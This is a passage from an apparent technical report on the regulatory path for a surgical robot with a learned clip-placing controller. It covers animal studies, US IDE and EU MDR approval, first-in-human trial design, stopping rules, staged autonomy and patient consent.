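- Follow-up. The study should last long enough for the harm in question to appear. A bile leak usually shows within days, whereas a narrowing of the duct from scar tissue can take weeks or months, so a seven-day study would miss most of them.
- Numbers. The company has to justify how many animals it uses. Fourteen would give a 96% chance of seeing at least one case of a complication that affects one animal in five.
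- Examination. A veterinary pathologist examines the tissue, including under the microscope, and the report accounts for every animal, including those that died early.

A study meant to support safety should also follow good laboratory practice (GLP), a set of US rules on how laboratories run and record non-clinical safety studies. GLP requires a written protocol, a study director with overall responsibility, a quality assurance unit independent of the study, and an archive of raw data. Exploratory work is exempt. If an animal study did not follow GLP, the company has to explain why when it asks to study the device in people.

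Good laboratory practice (GLP) rules date from the 1970s, when laboratories were usually testing chemicals. Laboratories have to identify precisely what they tested, which for a learned controller means the exact parameters, the software around them and the safety settings. If the company retrains the controller after the last animal test, the retrained version is a different article from the one tested. The raw data would include the video, the commands and every intervention by the surgeon, so that a reviewer could check whether the surgeon had to rescue an operation counted as successful.

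An animal study is useful for exposing problems that the other tests cannot produce, such as a controller that keeps pulling when an artery tears. A study of reasonable size cannot show that the robot clips the wrong duct in fewer than 0.2% of operations. The company can learn more from each animal by planning events such as arterial tears, and by having the robot also clip other small vessels, which gives more attempts per animal, though not independent ones.

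### What EU law asks

The MDR lists animal tests among the pre-clinical evidence that a company may need for its technical documentation and its application to study a device in people. The company must show compliance with the EU's good laboratory practice rules where they apply. The MDR does not specify a species or a number of animals. The competent authority, and later the notified body, judges whether the evidence is sufficient.

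A separate law, Directive 2010/63/EU, governs the use of live animals. A national authority has to approve each project after weighing the expected benefit against the harm to the animals. Researchers may not use a live animal where EU law recognises another method that gives the result. They must also use as few animals as the question allows and cause as little suffering as possible. The directive does not cover organs from a slaughterhouse, which is another reason to learn as much as possible from them first.

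The FDA's reviewers may want more animals, while an EU project authority will ask why fewer would not be enough. A company running one study for both should therefore state which complication it wants to detect and the lowest rate the study should be able to detect, and calculate the number of animals from these.

### The argument over animal tests and simulation

Device makers disputed the FDA's expectations long before the 2026 draft guidance on surgical robots. When the agency published an earlier draft guidance on animal studies, AdvaMed called it confusing, according to Citeline's *US FDA Draft Guidance On Medical Device Animal Studies Is 'Confusing'*. The animal rights group PETA also objected. According to RAPS, it wanted the FDA to explain how companies could get feedback on replacing animal studies and to add an appendix of validated alternatives.

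Both arguments came up again in the comments on the robot draft. According to RAPS, industry and patient groups raised questions about animal testing and the evaluation of simulation.

Avania, a contract research company that runs device studies, wants the FDA to let companies omit new chronic animal studies if they can justify it (Targeted News Service carried the letter on 8 December). There is a good case for this with a surgeon-controlled robot. If its instruments close the same clip with the same force as an older model's, the tissue should heal the same way, and testing more animals would add little. The argument could extend to a learned controller, since tissue heals the same way around a correctly placed clip whether a surgeon or the controller placed it.

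In the German study of ROBODOC, the tendon damage came to light only after accurately placed hips had dislocated. A controller that pulls too hard on the gallbladder could likewise place every clip correctly and still cause a leak days later. At least one survival study therefore seems justified for the first version of a controller that handles tissue. An exemption would be easier to defend for a later robot that uses the same controller with new arms.

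In a letter that Targeted News Service carried on 4 December, the group Cure Coalition called for the FDA to define standards of validation and equivalence for non-animal testing. Companies would then know in advance what a phantom or simulator has to achieve before it can replace an animal. At present each company has to negotiate this for its own device, and a cautious one will run the animal study anyway.

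Such a standard would be hard to write for a learned controller. The most direct way to show equivalence is to run the same frozen controller on the substitute and in animals and compare the results. Of the experiments here, Yee and colleagues came closest, but they retrained their controller between the two stages. Even a proper comparison would include only a few animals, and with four or eight, a substitute could be 30 percentage points too optimistic without anyone being able to tell.

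A narrower standard looks more achievable. The FDA could accept substitutes for animal studies when testing hazards that engineers can reproduce and measure, such as a frozen camera image or a duct that moves with breathing, and keep animal studies for bleeding, heat damage and healing.

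## Getting permission for the first study in people

Even after good results on phantoms, tissue and animals, the company needs approval before it can use its clip-placing robot on a patient. In the United States, the FDA and an institutional review board must both approve the study. In the European Union, the competent authority must approve it, and an ethics committee also reviews it. Regulators call the company the sponsor, and the surgeon who runs the study at a hospital the investigator.

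### The significant-risk test

The US rules are in Part 812 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the government publishes online in the eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions* (1980). Under Part 812, a study needs an application to the FDA if the device poses a "significant risk". The definition has four parts, and each requires a potential for serious risk to a participant's health, safety or welfare:

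1. The device is an implant.
2. The device supports or sustains life.
3. The device is of substantial importance in diagnosing or treating disease, or in preventing impairment of health.
4. The device otherwise presents such a potential.

The fourth part makes the others nearly redundant, so the main question is whether the device could do serious harm. A low probability of harm does not by itself make the risk non-significant. The clip-placing robot poses a significant risk because it could close a clip on the main bile duct. A study might not pose a significant risk if the controller only recorded where it would have placed each clip, while the surgeon did the work without seeing its output.

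The company first judges whether the study poses a significant risk. The review board then has to check that judgement unless the FDA has already decided, according to *Investigational Devices*, a page for researchers at the University of California, San Francisco. If the board agrees that the risk is not significant, the study can go ahead without an FDA application, although the rules on consent, monitoring and labelling still apply. If the board disagrees, the company has to apply to the FDA.

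### Robotic mastectomy: studies without permission

Part 812 exempts studies that use a cleared device for its cleared indications. This exemption is easy to read too broadly. The FDA's *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy* (August 2021) disclosed allegations that researchers were studying robotic mastectomy for cancer without the required oversight. The agency named no hospitals and did not say whether it had confirmed the allegations.

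No robot then had clearance for mastectomy, so the exemption did not apply. A hospital could make this mistake in good faith, because the robots were legally on the market, surgeons may use a device outside its indications to treat their own patients, and a local review board might conclude that no new device was involved. The FDA considered all such studies to be significant-risk and expected them to follow patients for cancer recurrence and survival. Its earlier clearances for operations such as hysterectomy relied on 30 days of follow-up.

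Whether an operation counts as treatment or research depends on its purpose, so two identical operations can be classified differently. A surgeon who chooses the robot because it seems best for one patient is practising medicine, while a surgeon who enrols patients to find out whether the operation is safe is running an investigation. This ambiguity would not help a company that loaded a learned controller onto a cleared da Vinci, because the FDA would not have cleared the software moving the arms.

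An investigator who repeatedly or deliberately breaks the rules can lose the right to run studies for any product the FDA regulates. The company has to report earlier studies in its later applications and explain any that did not comply. The FDA later cleared a da Vinci model for mastectomy, but that does not change whether the earlier studies needed permission.

### The IDE application

The application for an investigational device exemption contains the investigational plan, a report of all earlier testing, a description of how the company makes the device, the agreements that investigators sign, the labels and the consent forms. The plan sets out the study's purpose, protocol, risk analysis and monitoring.

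Two requirements are especially demanding for a learned controller. The company must describe "each anticipated change in the device" during the study, including any planned retraining. It must also summarise all relevant unpublished information it has, favourable or not, including any abandoned rounds of phantom tests.

The FDA has 30 days from receipt to respond. If it does not, the application counts as approved, though the company still needs the review board's approval. In guidance on these decisions, the FDA (2014) describes four outcomes:

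- Approval. The company may enrol patients up to the number, and at the number of hospitals, stated in the letter.
- Approval with conditions, formerly known as conditional approval. The company may start at once but has to resolve the listed issues within 45 days. It can continue while the FDA reviews its answers. Flaws in the consent form are an exception, because the company has to correct them before it enrols anyone.
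- Staged approval, with or without conditions. The company may treat some of the patients while it collects further evidence. In the FDA's example, the agency wants seven-day safety data on the first 30 of 300 patients but allows the company to enrol 50, so that the study does not stop during the review.
- Disapproval. The company may not start until it has answered the FDA's objections and received a new decision.

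Since 2012, US law has prevented the FDA from disapproving a study because its results may not support a later marketing application. The agency can still point out such weaknesses, but the company may ignore the advice. Investors and patients therefore cannot infer from an approved IDE that the study is large enough to support marketing the robot.

Showing benefit is likely to be the harder requirement for the clip-placing robot. The FDA can disapprove a study if the risks outweigh the expected benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge to be gained. When a device poses substantial risks and patients have alternatives, the agency generally wants initial evidence that patients are likely to benefit. Surgeons already clip the cystic duct by hand, and injuries to the main bile duct are rare. The first patients may gain nothing from the robot, so the company has to keep the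 added risk very small and explain what it will learn from the study that it could not learn from another animal study.

### The institutional review board

The review board can approve the study, require changes or reject it, whatever the FDA decides. It also keeps reviewing the study once it is under way. A company can apply to the board before or after it applies to the FDA, but some wait for the FDA's decision because the protocol often changes during the agency's review. Until both have approved the study, surgeons may ask patients whether they would be interested in taking part, but may not ask for written consent.

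Part 812 does not require a board to include anyone who understands machine learning. The company should give the board the same account of the controller's failures that it gives the FDA, and offer to pay for an independent expert whom the board chooses.

### Early feasibility studies

A company can learn some things about its robot only in a patient, and may then want to change the design. *Investigational Device Exemptions (IDEs) for Early Feasibility Medical Device Clinical Studies* (2013) describes the FDA's programme for this situation. An early feasibility study usually has fewer than ten patients and starts before the design is final. It still needs an IDE if the risk is significant, but the FDA may accept less laboratory and animal evidence than it would for a larger study. The company has to explain why further tests outside the body would not answer its questions.

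Evidence can wait if it matters little to the safety of the first few patients. The FDA has no list for learned controllers, but this principle suggests the following division for the clip-placing robot.

| Evidence | Can it wait? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Years of wear on the arms and motors | Yes | A few operations need only short-term durability |
| Proof that the wrong-duct rate is below 0.2% | Yes, if the surgeon confirms every clip | Showing it takes about 1,500 independent attempts |
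| Performance on inflamed or unusual ducts | Yes, if the study excludes those patients | The first patients will not have them |
| Usability tests of the final screen design | Yes | The design may change |
| Sterility, electrical safety and the safety of materials that touch tissue | No | A fault could harm the first patient |
| Verification of the software version used in the study, including its runtime limits | No | The limits have to work from the first operation |
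| Tests of the stop control and of takeover by the study's own surgeons | No | The surgeon is the main protection |
| Consent, ethical review and monitoring | No | The programme does not relax these rules |

The second and seventh rows depend on each other. Suppose the phantom evidence is equivalent to 44 independent trials without a failure, so the true wrong-duct rate could be as high as 7%. At that rate, if surgeons overlook 40% of wrong placements and each of these causes an injury, the risk is 2.8% per patient, and the chance that at least one of ten patients is injured is about 25%. If a dye image before each clip reduces the share overlooked to 2%, the chance across ten patients falls to about 1.4%. The company can therefore postpone proving that the controller rarely errs only if it can already show that surgeons catch the errors.

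### Applying in the European Union

Articles 62 to 81 of the MDR govern clinical investigations. The company applies to the competent authority of each country involved. The authority has ten days, or 15 if it extends the period, to check that the file is complete. The date it confirms this is the validation date. The waiting period after that date depends on the class of device (European Union, 2017).

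| Device | When the study may begin |
|---|---|
| Class I, and non-invasive Class IIa or IIb | Immediately after validation, unless national law says otherwise |
| Invasive Class IIa or IIb, and all Class III | After the authority has authorised the study, within 45 days of validation, or 65 if it consults experts |

In both cases, a nationwide negative opinion from an ethics committee still blocks the study. The clip-placing robot is invasive, so it needs authorisation and faces the same wait whether it belongs in Class IIb or Class III. If the file is complete and the authority has no questions, the process takes at most 80 days. If the authority asks for more information, the count of days pauses until the company answers. Unlike in the United States, a company with an invasive device cannot treat silence as permission.

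The European Parliament and Council created a coordinated assessment for studies in several countries, in which one of those countries takes the lead. The lead country circulates a draft report within 26 days, the others comment by day 38, and the final report is due by day 45. For now, the procedure applies only where the countries concerned agree to use it.

The authority examines whether the expected clinical benefits justify the remaining risks, and whether the sample size, comparator and outcome measures will produce reliable data. It must refuse a study that is unsuitable for providing evidence about the device. The device must also meet the MDR's general safety requirements, except for the aspects under investigation. The company could name the controller's ability to find the duct as such an aspect, but not the sterility of the instruments or the reliability of the stop control. This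 exception has much the same effect as the FDA's early feasibility programme, but gives the company less guidance on what it can leave until later.

Under the MDR, the hospital running the study has to be similar to those where the company intends surgeons to use the robot. Running the first study only at a specialist centre with the newest cameras may be safest, but that is hard to reconcile with a plan to sell to district hospitals. The company also needs insurance or a similar arrangement to compensate injured participants.

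The company uses the investigator's brochure to tell surgeons and reviewers what it knows about the device. Annex XV of the MDR lists the brochure's contents, which include the device's description and instructions, the results of laboratory, tissue and animal tests, software verification and validation, existing clinical data, and the known or foreseeable risks. For a learned controller, the brochure should show surgeons examples of images on which the controller failed, because error rates alone would not teach them what to look for.

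ISO 14155 is the international standard for good clinical practice in device studies. It covers planning, consent, monitoring, record keeping and the reporting of harm, and requires the sponsor to identify the device precisely, including the software version. The standard is voluntary, but following it is the usual way to satisfy an EU authority. It also helps in the United States, because the FDA accepts foreign studies that follow good clinical practice, provided it can inspect or otherwise verify the data. The company has to state whether the device in the foreign study was identical to the one in its US application. A device whose controller has been retrained since the study is not identical.

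### What the dossier for a learned controller should contain

The table lists what the company should add to a normal application. "Required" means a US or EU rule applies to the study itself. "Guidance" means the FDA has recommended the item, in some cases for other kinds of device or for marketing submissions.

| Item | Contents for the clip-placing robot | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | An identifier for the parameters, surrounding software, settings and camera | Required: Part 812 calls for a description of each important component |
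| Planned changes | Every change expected during the study | Required: Part 812 |
| Freeze | A lock on the parameters, checked before each operation | Good practice |
| Known failure conditions | Error rates by patient group, examples of failures, and abandoned test rounds | Required: Part 812 and the EU brochure cover adverse results and known risks |
| Training data | Hospitals, cameras, surgeons, patients in each group, and how the company separated test data | Guidance: closed-loop control (2023) and the draft on AI-enabled devices (2025) |
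| Runtime limits | Each limit, the safe state for each phase, and test results | Required in outline, as part of showing how the study minimises risk. Guidance on closed-loop control gives the detail |
| Takeover tests | How many hidden errors surgeons stopped, and how quickly | Guidance: closed-loop control |
| Logging | Controller commands, filtered commands and surgeon actions | Guidance: closed-loop control. Storing the images as well is good practice |
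| Version history | Which version each phantom, tissue and animal test used, and what changed afterwards | Good practice |
| Consent wording | A plain statement that trained software will move the instrument, and what happens if it errs | Required: participants must understand the nature and risks of the study. The exact wording is good practice |

The version history deserves more weight than its status suggests. Without it, a reviewer could credit the study version with an earlier version's results, such as the cadaver results that Yee and colleagues obtained before retraining. The training-data entry is weaker than it looks because no rule for first studies defines how much detail is enough. The company should agree on the level of detail with the FDA in its pre-submission.

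### Changing the controller during the study

After a few operations, the company may want to retrain the controller on the new recordings. In the United States, the company normally needs FDA approval of a supplement before it changes the device or the protocol, and often the review board's approval too. The FDA has the same 30 days to respond and can reach the same decisions. If it rejects the supplement, the original study may continue with the original device.

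Part 812 has an exception for smaller changes. The company can make a developmental change and then notify the FDA within five working days if the change responds to information from the study, does not significantly alter the design or basic principles of operation, and is supported by sound evidence. If the company relies on its own design testing for that evidence, it has to state that its risk analysis found no new risks.

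A company that retrains the network should submit a supplement. Retraining reopens every hazard that involves the controller, so the company would have to repeat most of its tests before it could rule out new risks. The fact that the network, the camera and the task stay the same is only a weak argument against submitting one.

In the EU, Article 75 of the MDR covers changes to a study that are likely to substantially affect participants' safety or rights, or the reliability of the data. The company must notify the authority and wait at least 38 days before making the change, and it may not proceed if the authority refuses or an ethics committee objects. The authority can extend the wait by seven days to consult experts.

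| Change | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording of a screen message | Five-day notice | Updated documents within a week |
| Lower speed limit after a near miss | Five-day notice, if tests show no new risk | Depends on the effect on safety and data |
| Controller retrained on the first patients | Supplement, approved before use | Substantial modification, with a 38-day wait |
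| Controller that also cuts the duct | New study, and probably a new IDE | New application |

If a patient is in immediate danger, the surgeon can depart from the plan without waiting for the FDA, and the company reports it within five working days.

The early feasibility programme is more flexible. A company can describe an expected change and the tests the new version must pass in its first application, and the FDA can approve the change on condition that the results are satisfactory. This could suit a single planned retraining, but it does not suit a model that learns after every operation, because the company could not describe the changes in advance.

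Retraining also divides the evidence between versions. If ten patients have no injury with one frozen version, the true injury rate could still be as high as 26%. If the company retrains after the fifth patient, it has only five patients on each version, and the upper limit for each is 45%. The company can legitimately pool the two groups only if it shows, on phantoms and tissue before the sixth operation, that the versions behave alike.

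## Designing and running the first study in people

With the approvals in place, the company can treat its first patients with the clip-placing robot. About ten operations are too few to establish how often the robot injures someone, but they can show whether a surgeon and the robot work together on living human anatomy as the earlier tests suggested, provided the company decides on the patients, the task, the measurements and the stopping rules before it starts.

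### Choosing the patients and the step

The first study should enroll adults having a planned operation for gallstones, with no acute inflammation, no earlier surgery in the upper abdomen, and a scan that shows an ordinary cystic duct. These patients have the least to gain, because surgeons seldom struggle with such cases. Patients with scarred or inflamed ducts might benefit more, but the controller has been trained on the fewest examples of them, and the surgeon would find it harder to take over by hand if something went wrong. Claims about these patients should wait for later studies.

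Selection rules only help if the team applies them strictly. In *Unleashing the Potential*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2025) treated four patients for a bulge in the abdominal aorta, using a robot to place a stent graft, a fabric-covered metal tube, inside the artery. Their definition of difficult anatomy included a neck (the healthy stretch of artery above the bulge) wider than 28 mm. They reported that no patient had difficult anatomy, but they listed one patient's neck at 29.7 mm. The operation succeeded, and a programmed robot follows the same path whether or not the patient is within the limits. With a learned controller, a patient slightly outside the limits may be a case of distribution shift, and nobody can tell beforehand whether a small excess matters.

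The robot should perform a single step that has a clear start and end and that the surgeon can redo by hand. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* predicts that early clinical use will take this form, with validated subtasks within an operation that a clinician supervises. In the gallbladder operation, the surgeon would clear the area, confirm the two structures and mark the duct. The robot would then place a clip, and the surgeon would cut.

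The company could narrow the task further by having the robot place only the clip on the gallbladder side. That clip sits farthest from the main bile duct and is removed with the gallbladder, so placing it slightly crooked does no lasting harm. The surgeon would place the other two by hand. This would not protect a patient if the robot clipped the wrong tube, or test how well the controller keeps its distance from the junction.

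### How many people

The phases of drug testing suit surgery badly. *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* gives three reasons: results depend on the surgeon's skill, developers keep changing the device in response to early cases, and surgeons and patients often have preferences that make randomisation difficult. Surgeons therefore have their own framework for early studies, IDEAL (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study), first published in 2009. According to *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery*, the Idea stage involves fewer than ten highly selected patients, and the Development stage involves a few selected patients.

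Actual studies are about this size. The aortic study had four patients, and MedTech Dive reports that an FDA-approved early feasibility study of the Symani robot in brain surgery began with three adults. Surgeons steer Symani by hand, and the FDA had already authorised it for reconnecting tiny vessels elsewhere in the body.

Patient numbers alone are a poor guide to how mature trained software is. *From scanner to scalpel*, which adapts IDEAL to AI, notes that an algorithm may have been trained on millions of past cases and still have no evidence from live use. The paper bases the IDEAL stage on the risk, the variety of hospitals, the precision of the estimates and whether testing was retrospective, silent or live.

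The IDEAL group's guidance on robots, which Guzman and colleagues summarise, recommends examining the AI components separately, then testing in simulation, and only then treating people. Separate examination is difficult for a controller trained by behaviour cloning, because a single network may both find the duct and move the jaws. The company can work around this by also training the network to mark the duct on the image and then scoring the marks, but a correct mark does not prove that the movement relies on it.

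Under the guidance, developers should also document changes to the device openly, according to *Upcoming multi-visceral robotic surgery systems*. For the clip-placing robot, each patient's result should be recorded with the version of the controller used.

### What to measure

The main outcome should be harm: bile duct injury, bile leak, bleeding that needs repair, and any further operation, counted over at least 30 days. A duct can narrow months later, so the company should keep checking patients' liver blood tests for about a year. Secondary outcomes describe the robot's performance, such as where each clip closed and how long it took.

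The third group concerns the surgeon and robot as a team. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting failure modes, safety stops, near misses and how often people intervened, alongside average success. Granados and colleagues at King's College London also want standard trial measures for human-robot interaction, according to epocrates' *AI surgical robots are coming, but regulation isn’t ready* (2026).

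These measures can conflict with a badly chosen main outcome. Liang and colleagues counted an operation as a technical success only if the robot deployed the graft without additional manual intervention. Under such a definition, an early takeover counts as a failure, which gives the surgeon a reason to wait in case the robot recovers. The clip-placing study should record a takeover as a neutral event, and independent surgeons should later judge from the video whether it was necessary.

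When calculating the success rate, the company should count every patient on whom the team meant to use the robot. epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026) gives a success rate of 94.5% at the first needle insertion among 1,633 outpatients for Aletta, a blood-drawing robot made by the Dutch company Vitestro. The robot had found no suitable vein in another 110 outpatients, and including them lowered the rate to 88.5%.

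DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early clinical studies of AI decision support, covers many of these points. It focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials, and its developers consulted 151 experts from 20 stakeholder groups, according to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. The items include the intended patients and users, and how the system will fit into care. For larger trials, SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol and CONSORT-AI covers the final report, including the analysis of errors, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*.

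DECIDE-AI is designed for software that advises a clinician, so it suits a controller that suggests a clip site better than one that closes the clip. A company testing a robot should also report the runtime limits, any human takeovers, and a log of every command. The guideline sets no minimum standard for results, so a study of a dangerous robot could still follow it completely.

### Who supervises

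The surgeon at the console holds the stop control and can return to manual control at any moment. A second surgeon at the operating table should have a separate stop control and a view of the patient. An engineer can watch the software's status but should not be able to change its settings during the operation. Everyone should rehearse on a phantom what happens after a stop, including who removes the instrument if the arm freezes.

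Surgeons and company staff want the study to succeed, which makes them poor judges of whether it should continue. A small committee of outside surgeons, a statistician and someone who understands machine learning should review each case, with access to the video and logs, and have the authority to pause the study. Under the US rules for device studies, a surgeon has ten working days to report an unexpected harm from the device to the company and the review board. A hospital that performs a study operation every week could treat another patient in that time, so the protocol should require a report the same day.

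### When to stop

Suppose the company plans ten patients and agrees to stop at the second serious event. If the true rate of serious events is p and patients are independent, the chance that the study stops is

P(stop) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities of no events and of exactly one event. The table compares this rule with a stricter one that stops at the first event.

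| True rate of serious events | Chance of stopping at the first event | Chance of stopping at the second event |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 9% |
| 10% | 65% | 26% |
| 25% | 94% | 76% |

If these patients would face a 5% event rate whoever operated, the two-event rule would stop the study by mistake 9% of the time. If the robot's true rate is 25%, the rule would stop the study 76% of the time, so a dangerous robot would reach the end in about one study in four. The stricter rule would stop nearly all studies of dangerous robots, but also 40% of studies of acceptable ones. With only ten patients, no rule can reliably stop dangerous robots and rarely stop acceptable ones.

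The spacing of patients matters as much as the threshold. At a true rate of 25%, the chance that the second event has happened by the fifth patient is only 37%. A leak may also take several days to show, so if the hospital treats all ten patients in one week, the stopping rule may be met only after everyone has been treated. The company could wait 30 days after the first patient and leave at least a week between the next few.

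The company needs a separate stopping rule for main bile duct injury, the complication it fears most. If the robot matches surgeons' rate of about 0.3%, the chance of seeing one or more of these injuries in ten patients is about 3%. A single one should stop the study, because it is far more likely to come from a dangerous robot than from bad luck.

Near misses give an earlier warning than injuries. With a dye image before each clip, the pessimistic figures from the permission stage gave about a 1.4% chance of an injury in ten patients. The same figures, with a 7% rate of wrong approaches, give about a 52% chance of at least one wrong approach among those ten patients. Pausing the study after any wrong approach therefore gives a realistic chance of detecting the fault before it hurts anyone.

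If none of the ten patients has a serious event, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of serious events is 26%, calculated as for the phantom trials by solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05. If one event occurs and the study runs to the end, the bound rises to 39%. Ten patients without a serious event are therefore a reason to treat the next group under the same precautions, but not evidence that the robot is as safe as a surgeon.

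US rules also require a company to end the affected study if it decides that an unexpected harm presents an unreasonable risk. It must do so within five working days of that decision, and no later than 15 working days after it first learned of the harm. Restarting a significant-risk study then requires approval from both the FDA and the review board.

### Releasing autonomy in stages

The company can reduce the risk to the first patients by giving the controller authority gradually. The thresholds below are illustrative.

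| Stage | What the controller does | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Calculates its choices while the surgeon operates without seeing them | No wrong duct in 299 consecutive patients, and correct refusals when the duct is hidden |
| Approval | Moves after the surgeon accepts the target, pauses, and closes the clip only after a second approval | No wrong approach in 299 patients, and takeover tests in which surgeons overlook no more than one error in ten |
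| Supervision | Places the clip unless the surgeon stops it | A larger comparison with surgeons |

In shadow mode the controller receives the live images but has no connection to the motors. Afterwards, reviewers compare the duct it chose with the one that an X-ray with dye confirmed. Patients face almost no added risk, so the company can include hundreds of them, even the inflamed cases that the treatment study will exclude. As with independent phantom trials, 299 patients without a wrong choice would support a 1% limit on the rate of wrong choices. Ten hospitals doing 150 operations each could supply the 1,497 patients needed for the 0.2% limit in a year. This evidence is much stronger than repeated runs on a few phantoms because each patient's anatomy is different.

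In shadow mode, the surgeon's movements determine every image the controller receives, so the controller never has to recover from its own small errors, which is where behaviour cloning tends to fail. Shadow mode can therefore show that the controller recognises the duct, but it provides little evidence of whether the controller can reach it.

The approval stage adds movement, and a surgeon can preview a programmed robot's movements more fully than a learned controller's. Liang and colleagues divided their operation into steps with set distances, speeds and angles, and the surgeon pressed a button before each one. In a rehearsal on a printed artery, for instance, the screen showed that the next step would advance the graft by 4 mm. A controller that calculates a small movement several times a second has no finished path to display, so the surgeon cannot approve the whole movement in advance.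 The surgeon can still approve a target and a boundary, and the robot can pause when it reaches the target.

First use in people can also expose faults in AI planning that looked good on phantoms. *Robot-assisted biopsy a bibliometric analysis of global trends, hotspots, and emerging frontiers* reports that, for needle-placement robots, AI planning was more accurate than manual puncture in phantom experiments. The first human use showed that the formula for ranking possible needle paths needed more work. A doctor who has to approve each path can reject a badly ranked one without harm to the patient.

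If the surgeon is inattentive at the approval stage, the clip is delayed, but under supervision it closes anyway. Before moving to supervision, the company therefore has to know how often surgeons miss errors. If they miss one in ten, the risk analysis allows a wrong-approach rate of 1%, which is why the table lists 299 patients. Ten patients are too few to justify the move, so the first study should stay at the approval stage throughout.

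Vitestro's plan for testing Aletta, its blood-drawing robot, is a clear published example of staging. According to its trial record, *Autonomous Blood Drawing Optimization and Performance Testing (ADOPT)* (2023), one phase tests the technology, such as ultrasound detection, without a needle. In the early needle phases, hospital patients have the robot's draw in addition to the usual manual one. A phase of 374 participants tests whether the robot is no worse than manual drawing. The robot's draw replaces the manual one only in the last phase, which has 8,744 participants. Vitestro also planned to release functions, such as an automatic tourniquet, one at a time. A study of the clip-placing robot can't add a robotic procedure to the usual one, because a gallbladder can be removed only once, so it has to use shadow mode instead.

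### Robots that have already treated people

Several automated robots have gone through a first use in people. The table shows how far each relied on learned control.

| Robot and task | People and result | Was the control learned? | Who could intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletta, blood drawing | 1,633 draws, 94.5% successful at the first attempt | Not described as learned; software picks the vein from ultrasound | A trained supervisor, plus automatic stops |
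| Thyroid ultrasound robot | Scans close in quality to those of clinicians | Partly, through reinforcement learning | Safety staff |
| Hip exoskeleton | Walking took about 24% less energy | Yes, trained in simulation | The wearer |
| Perceptive's dental robot | The company announced a first tooth preparation in 2024, without a published trial | Described as AI-driven, with no details of motion control | No published protocol |
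| Aortic stent-graft robot | Four patients, all successful | No, programmed steps | The surgeon, who approved each step |
| Polaris, cataract surgery | Ten patients, no adverse events | Trained image analysis guides the arms; the motion control is not described as learned | The surgeon |

Aletta, a robot that draws blood, has the most evidence. In August 2026, the FDA authorised it through the De Novo route for use on adults in outpatient settings. A phlebotomist, a person trained to draw blood, supervises up to three devices at once. If the patient moves too much, the needle detaches and the draw stops. Adverse events occurred in 0.6% of draws, and all were mild.

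The trial had no comparison group, though, and Vitestro paid for it. According to epocrates, the researchers compared the robot with published success rates of 93% to 97% for trained staff, and the data the FDA reviewed remain unpublished. The trial's lead author, Vitestro's chief medical officer, said in Clinical Chemistry's *Performance, safety, and patient experience of an autonomous robotic phlebotomy device* (2026) that other laboratories could probably expect similar results. The subgroup results support this, with 92.7% success in patients who described their veins as difficult, but all three sites were Dutch hospital services.

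The evidence for an earlier blood-drawing robot was much weaker. Rutgers' *First clinical trial of an automated blood drawing and testing device* reports that a prototype succeeded in 87% of 31 people.

The aortic study shows that a robot can carry out a sequence inside a patient with approval at every step. The robot halted if it met more than 2 newtons of resistance, and surgeons followed the patients for six months. However, four successes in four patients are compatible with a true success rate as low as 40%.

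Two of the study's other claims go further than its evidence. Liang and colleagues suggest that automation reduced the influence of surgical experience, because doctors with different levels of experience supervised the four operations. But one experienced doctor planned all four. The study also reports savings in operating time and radiation, but it compared automatic runs on printed models with earlier operations on the patients whose scans were used to make the models. A silicone artery needs less care than a person, so the comparison cannot show how much of the savings came from automation.

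Ten cataract operations with the Polaris robot come closest to a staged trial of surgical autonomy. Krader's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* reports that Uday Devgan fully controlled the robot in five operations and combined control with supervision in the other five. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World's First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025) reports that all ten patients received a standard operation without adverse events. Neither account gives the criteria for giving the robot more of the work. With no events in five patients, the true event rate could still be as high as 45% (one-sided 95% confidence limit). The results also come from an older design, because by June 2026 the robot had gained a second arm for work inside the eye.

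Learned control has mostly been used on people from outside the body. The thyroid robot used reinforcement learning to help find the gland with an ultrasound probe on the neck. In 2024, Luo, Su and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a controller trained entirely in simulation could assist people walking, running and climbing stairs in a hip exoskeleton. An exoskeleton user who dislikes the assistance can stop walking, but an anaesthetised patient has no similar way to respond. The main example of learned control in the operating room is Maestro, which moves a surgeon's camera.

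No human study published by December 2026 appears to describe a learned controller that cut, clipped or stitched a patient's tissue, so the first company to test such a controller in patients will have no directly comparable human results to plan from. The closest evidence is the rabbit study by Yee and colleagues, who believe it was the first time a learned controller had fired an electrosurgical instrument in a living animal.

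### Consent when nobody can fully explain the controller

A patient may reasonably ask why the robot would choose one path to the duct over another, but if a neural network makes that choice, the developers may not know. The Hamlyn Symposium's *The role and risks of AI in the future of surgical robotics* asks whether consent then becomes "more procedural than truly informed".

One answer is that doctors have long used treatments that nobody fully understood, including general anaesthetics, and patients could still consent because they knew the likely effects. That answer depends on a long record of earlier patients. The first people to receive a learned surgical controller have no such record, so the consent discussion has to convey how little anyone knows. For the clip-placing robot, it should cover at least the following:

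- Trained software will move the clip applier, and its developers cannot always predict or explain its choices.
- No patient, or only a stated number, has had the procedure before.
- The tests found particular failures, which the surgeon can show on video.
- The surgeon can take over at any time but may not notice every error.
- Surgeons usually place these clips safely by hand, so the patient may gain nothing by taking part.

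Any numbers in the consent form should include their uncertainty. "The software chose the right duct in all 299 silent operations, but the error rate could still be as high as one in 100" is more honest than "no errors in testing". If the company lacks such data, the form should state that.

Patients under anaesthesia cannot withdraw, unlike patients giving blood to the Aletta robot, who can pull away. Surgeon and patient should therefore agree beforehand that the surgeon will return to manual control whenever in doubt. Someone other than the operating surgeon should lead the consent discussion, because patients may find it hard to refuse the person about to operate on them. The consent form should also disclose any payments from the company.

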